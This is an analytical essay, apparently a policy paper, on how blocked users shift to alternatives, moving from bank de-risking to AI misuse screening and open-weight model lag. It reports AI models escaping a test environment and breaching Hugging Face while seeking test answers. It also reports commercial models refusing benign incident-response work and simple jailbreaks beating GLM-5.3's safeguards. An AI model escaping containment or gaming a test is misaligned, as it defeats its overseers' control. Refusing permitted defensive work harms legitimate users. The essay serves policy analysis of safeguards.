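- In August 2025 President Trump ordered American regulators to stop treating damage to a bank's reputation as grounds for criticising its choice of customers, and to look for banks that had closed accounts over politics or religion. The order left the secrecy of reports in place.
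- From July 2027, an EU regulation will require meaningful human involvement when software decides to refuse or end a customer relationship. According to Huyut, customers will be able to get an explanation and challenge the decision.

### When banks drop whole groups

Banks sometimes drop a whole type of customer, such as the remittance firms that send migrants' earnings home, without assessing each one. Suppose one remittance firm in 200 launders money, compared with one in 2,000 other small businesses. Remittance firms would be ten times as risky, yet closing the accounts of 250 of them would remove about one launderer and 249 honest firms. Closing them can still make sense for the bank. If an account earns £2,000 a year and proper monitoring costs £5,000, the bank loses money on it even before counting the risk of a fine. A 2023 US Treasury review concluded that low profits were the main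 reason banks drop such customers.

In 2013 Barclays told about 250 money-transfer firms that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, the largest carrier of remittances to Somalia, which had almost no banks and received well over $1 billion a year in remittances. Dahabshiil won a temporary court order and then time to find alternatives. Most smaller firms couldn't afford a similar legal fight. In 2015 Merchants Bank of California, which handled most transfers from the US to Somalia, closed its Somali remittance accounts after regulators criticised its controls.

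Charities that work in war zones have the same trouble. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, which campaigns for such groups, about two thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported problems with banks. Delayed transfers were far more common than closed accounts, which affected about 6%. About four in ten said they had resorted to carrying or sending cash.

In 2014 HSBC told the Finsbury Park Mosque in London that its account fell outside the bank's "risk appetite", without further explanation. The mosque later found that World-Check, a commercial database that banks use to screen customers, had listed it under terrorism. The listing was based on the mosque's notorious past, before new trustees took over in 2005. World-Check's owner, Thomson Reuters, apologised in 2017 and paid £10,000 in damages. The mosque could correct the mistake only because it had found the source,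 and it had to sue the data supplier because the bank had no duty to reconsider.

The best evidence on where money goes when banks close or restrict accounts is from 2018, when Congress's auditors interviewed 12 money-transfer firms serving Somalia, Haiti, Liberia and Nepal. All 12 had lost bank accounts or had them restricted in the previous ten years, and nine had moved money outside the banking system as a result, for example with cash couriers. The sample is small, but these were licensed businesses that wanted bank accounts, so criminals with the same problem would presumably do no less. A wire transfer leaves a record that a bank can screen and police can search. When the money moves as cash, the authorities lose most of that information about honest and criminal senders alike. The Treasury couldn't tell the auditors how much had moved to cash, because its data didn't distinguish between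 cash and bank transfers.

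## Where blocked users go: other models, new accounts and other providers

Some hijackers turned to other kinds of attack, money-transfer firms without bank accounts sent couriers with cash, and a DNA buyer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Someone an AI company blocks can likewise open a new account, try a competitor or download an open-weight model. A block therefore prevents only the harm that the person can't do with the tools they can still get. Nobody can block the user of a downloaded model, so the better open-weight models are, the less any company's screening can achieve.

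### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a general index of AI ability that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

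The lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew daily because no better open-weight model appeared. The 64-day figure is more useful for judging a control, because for that long, people could get this level of ability only from companies able to refuse them. AI companies may have had equally good private models for longer, but the public couldn't use those.

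In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated it in mid-October using an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many hacking benchmarks into one score. The first version of the index used about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build an exploit (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*). The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list the closed models with the closest scores as GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. An error of three points would change the estimated lag by about a month.

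*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considered the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

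The estimated gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

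### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic used it that way with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and no meaningful safeguards. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models.

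Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so its comparison isn't neutral, but the main point doesn't depend on it. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, tested GLM-5.2 and found that it may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but noted that people who run such a model themselves can still get around its safeguards. The maker also can't ban them or withdraw the model. Z.ai at first restricted access to GLM-5.3, as American companies do with their models. In August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), only selected security partners could use it, in controlled environments. By mid-September its weights were public.

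A control on a new ability is therefore most useful for a limited time, perhaps two months for general ability and about five for hacking, if the recent pattern holds. It keeps some value afterwards because not every attacker will find and set up the alternative. Each new model restarts this period, so a company that always screens its newest model keeps a lead of a few months. Screening its older models does much less.

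The figures for biology are much rougher. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* cites an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety non-profit, which put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on both cybersecurity and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. Answering biology questions is only part of making a weapon, so catching up on these tests probably matters less than catching up in hacking, where the model can carry out more of the attack itself.

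### Blocking only what other models can't do

In June, after Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic made this kind of comparison by giving the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found. Every model tested, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic didn't say how much help the weaker models got. This matters because a model shown the right piece of code has an easier task than one that has to search a whole program.

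For the same reason, Anthropic's cybersecurity rules treat vulnerability finding as high-risk only when other available models can't do it. Anthropic also proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks whose first criterion is what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, regardless of its other features. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been rated serious, but the same jailbreak would now rate zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

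Judging a block by what it adds lowers m in the cost rule. That is sensible for one company but not if every company does it. Suppose four providers all have models that can do some dangerous task, and all four block it. If each considers only what the other models can do, each will conclude that its own block adds nothing, and all four will drop it. Attackers then get help that the four blocks together would have denied them.

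A better test is what attackers can actually obtain. While all four providers block the task, a provider that stopped blocking it would help attackers, so it should keep blocking. In June, Kimi K2.7 was much better evidence of what attackers could obtain than GPT-5.5, because OpenAI screens requests to GPT-5.5 but nobody can screen a downloaded copy of Kimi.

Even this version has a weak point, because if one of the four providers drops its block, the other three blocks will stop few people, which gives those providers a reason to drop theirs too. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. That would help, but it would not affect model weights that people have already downloaded.

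### What blocked attackers do next

Some attackers come back after a ban, like the operator in Anthropic's September threat report, and losing one account has little effect on resellers who have thousands. Evidence that attackers use open-weight models is harder to interpret. Axios reported that researchers at the security firm Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. But an agent is the software around a model, and open-source agents can also run on closed models, so the attackers may not have avoided a provider's screens.

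These anecdotes can't show what share of blocked attackers give up, and AI companies can't easily find out. A provider can sometimes link a new account to an old one, but it can't see a banned user running a model on rented computers. Its records will therefore include attackers who return carelessly, but not those who hide their return or leave for good.

*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026), a security practitioner's commentary, argues that criminals do no extra work unless forced to. They already use AI to write phishing messages and copy websites, but they still make enough money from years-old vulnerabilities that they rarely need new ones. A criminal like that might not bother to set up another model after a block. But if old methods work just as well, the block has prevented little, because the attack goes ahead without AI.

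The release of GLM-5.3 is the nearest thing to a natural experiment. In early October, over a month after Z.ai published the weights, Nathan Lambert argued that little had visibly changed and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted to being nervous about it. The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, since they don't show which models found the flaws, and many came from people trying to fix them. A quiet month is also weak evidence, because victims of a competent intrusion may not notice it for some time.

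The laboratory evidence on GLM-5.3 is clearer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, its researchers used the model to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert replies that an attacker still has to get victims to visit a malicious website and then profit from the access.

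### A security team that switched

The best-documented case of a harmless user switching is that of Hugging Face, the American company that hosts most of the world's open-weight models. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. The agent was running on OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026).

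To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face's security team had to give an AI model large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords in it, inside the company.

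Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) didn't name the model that refused, but DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identified Claude Opus and Fable. If that is right, the blocks were false positives even by Anthropic's narrow definition, or at best part of the safety margin, because Anthropic's published categories list incident response and log analysis as benign.

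Verified access might have helped, but only if the team had enrolled beforehand, because even a few days' wait for approval is too long for a company in the middle of a break-in.

One company's example doesn't show how common switching is, and this company is unusual because it has the staff and hardware to run a large model and a commercial interest in open models. Blocked biologists have an equally good reason to switch, because most of the models in SecureBio's benchmark answered nearly all the harmless questions. Some have presumably switched, but that is a guess.

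Switching can also save money, which makes it harder for a provider to win back the user. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $6.12 per task for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, at list prices.

Cases like this put pressure on providers to loosen their screens. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, responded to the breach by calling for broad access to AI for every defender. But the breach also revived a debate in Washington over whether to ban open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony, a Chinese open source GLM 5.2 AI*. A ban would bind American companies like Hugging Face much more than foreign attackers, who could keep the copies they have.

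### The same screen with more displacement

The effect of displacement on a screen is easy to calculate if one assumes how many attackers it really stops. Take the earlier example, in which the classifier flags 99 attackers and 50,000 harmless users. Then

harmless users flagged per attacker stopped = harmless users flagged / (attackers flagged × share truly stopped)

| Share of flagged attackers truly stopped | Attackers stopped | Harmless users flagged | Harmless users flagged per attacker stopped |
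|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 50,000 | 505 |
| 90% | 89 | 50,000 | 560 |
| 20% | 20 | 50,000 | 2,500 |

The classifier has the same detection rate, false positive rate and precision in every row. To bring the figure in the last row back to 560, the provider would have to cut its false positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.11%.

A provider can move down the table as open-weight models catch up, even if its screen doesn't change. Suppose 90% of flagged attackers have no alternative when a model comes out, but only 20% do six months later, after an open-weight model has caught up. If the numbers of users are the same in each half-year, the provider flags 50,000 harmless people in the second half-year to stop about 20 attackers. Switching the screen off would then be better unless a missed attacker does more harm than about 2,500 false flags. It is easy to believe that someone making a biological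 weapon would do that much harm, but harder to believe it of most hackers.

The figure in the last row is too high if attackers who go elsewhere end up with a weaker model. If the 79 displaced attackers do half as much harm as a result, the screen prevents as much harm as stopping 59 attackers outright, and the figure falls to about 840.

Harmless users can go elsewhere too, which lowers c, the cost of a false flag. Hugging Face probably lost a few hours. Someone who needs the newest model, or whose employer forbids Chinese models, loses much more. False flags harm honest users most in the months before other models catch up, which is also when the screen stops the most attackers.
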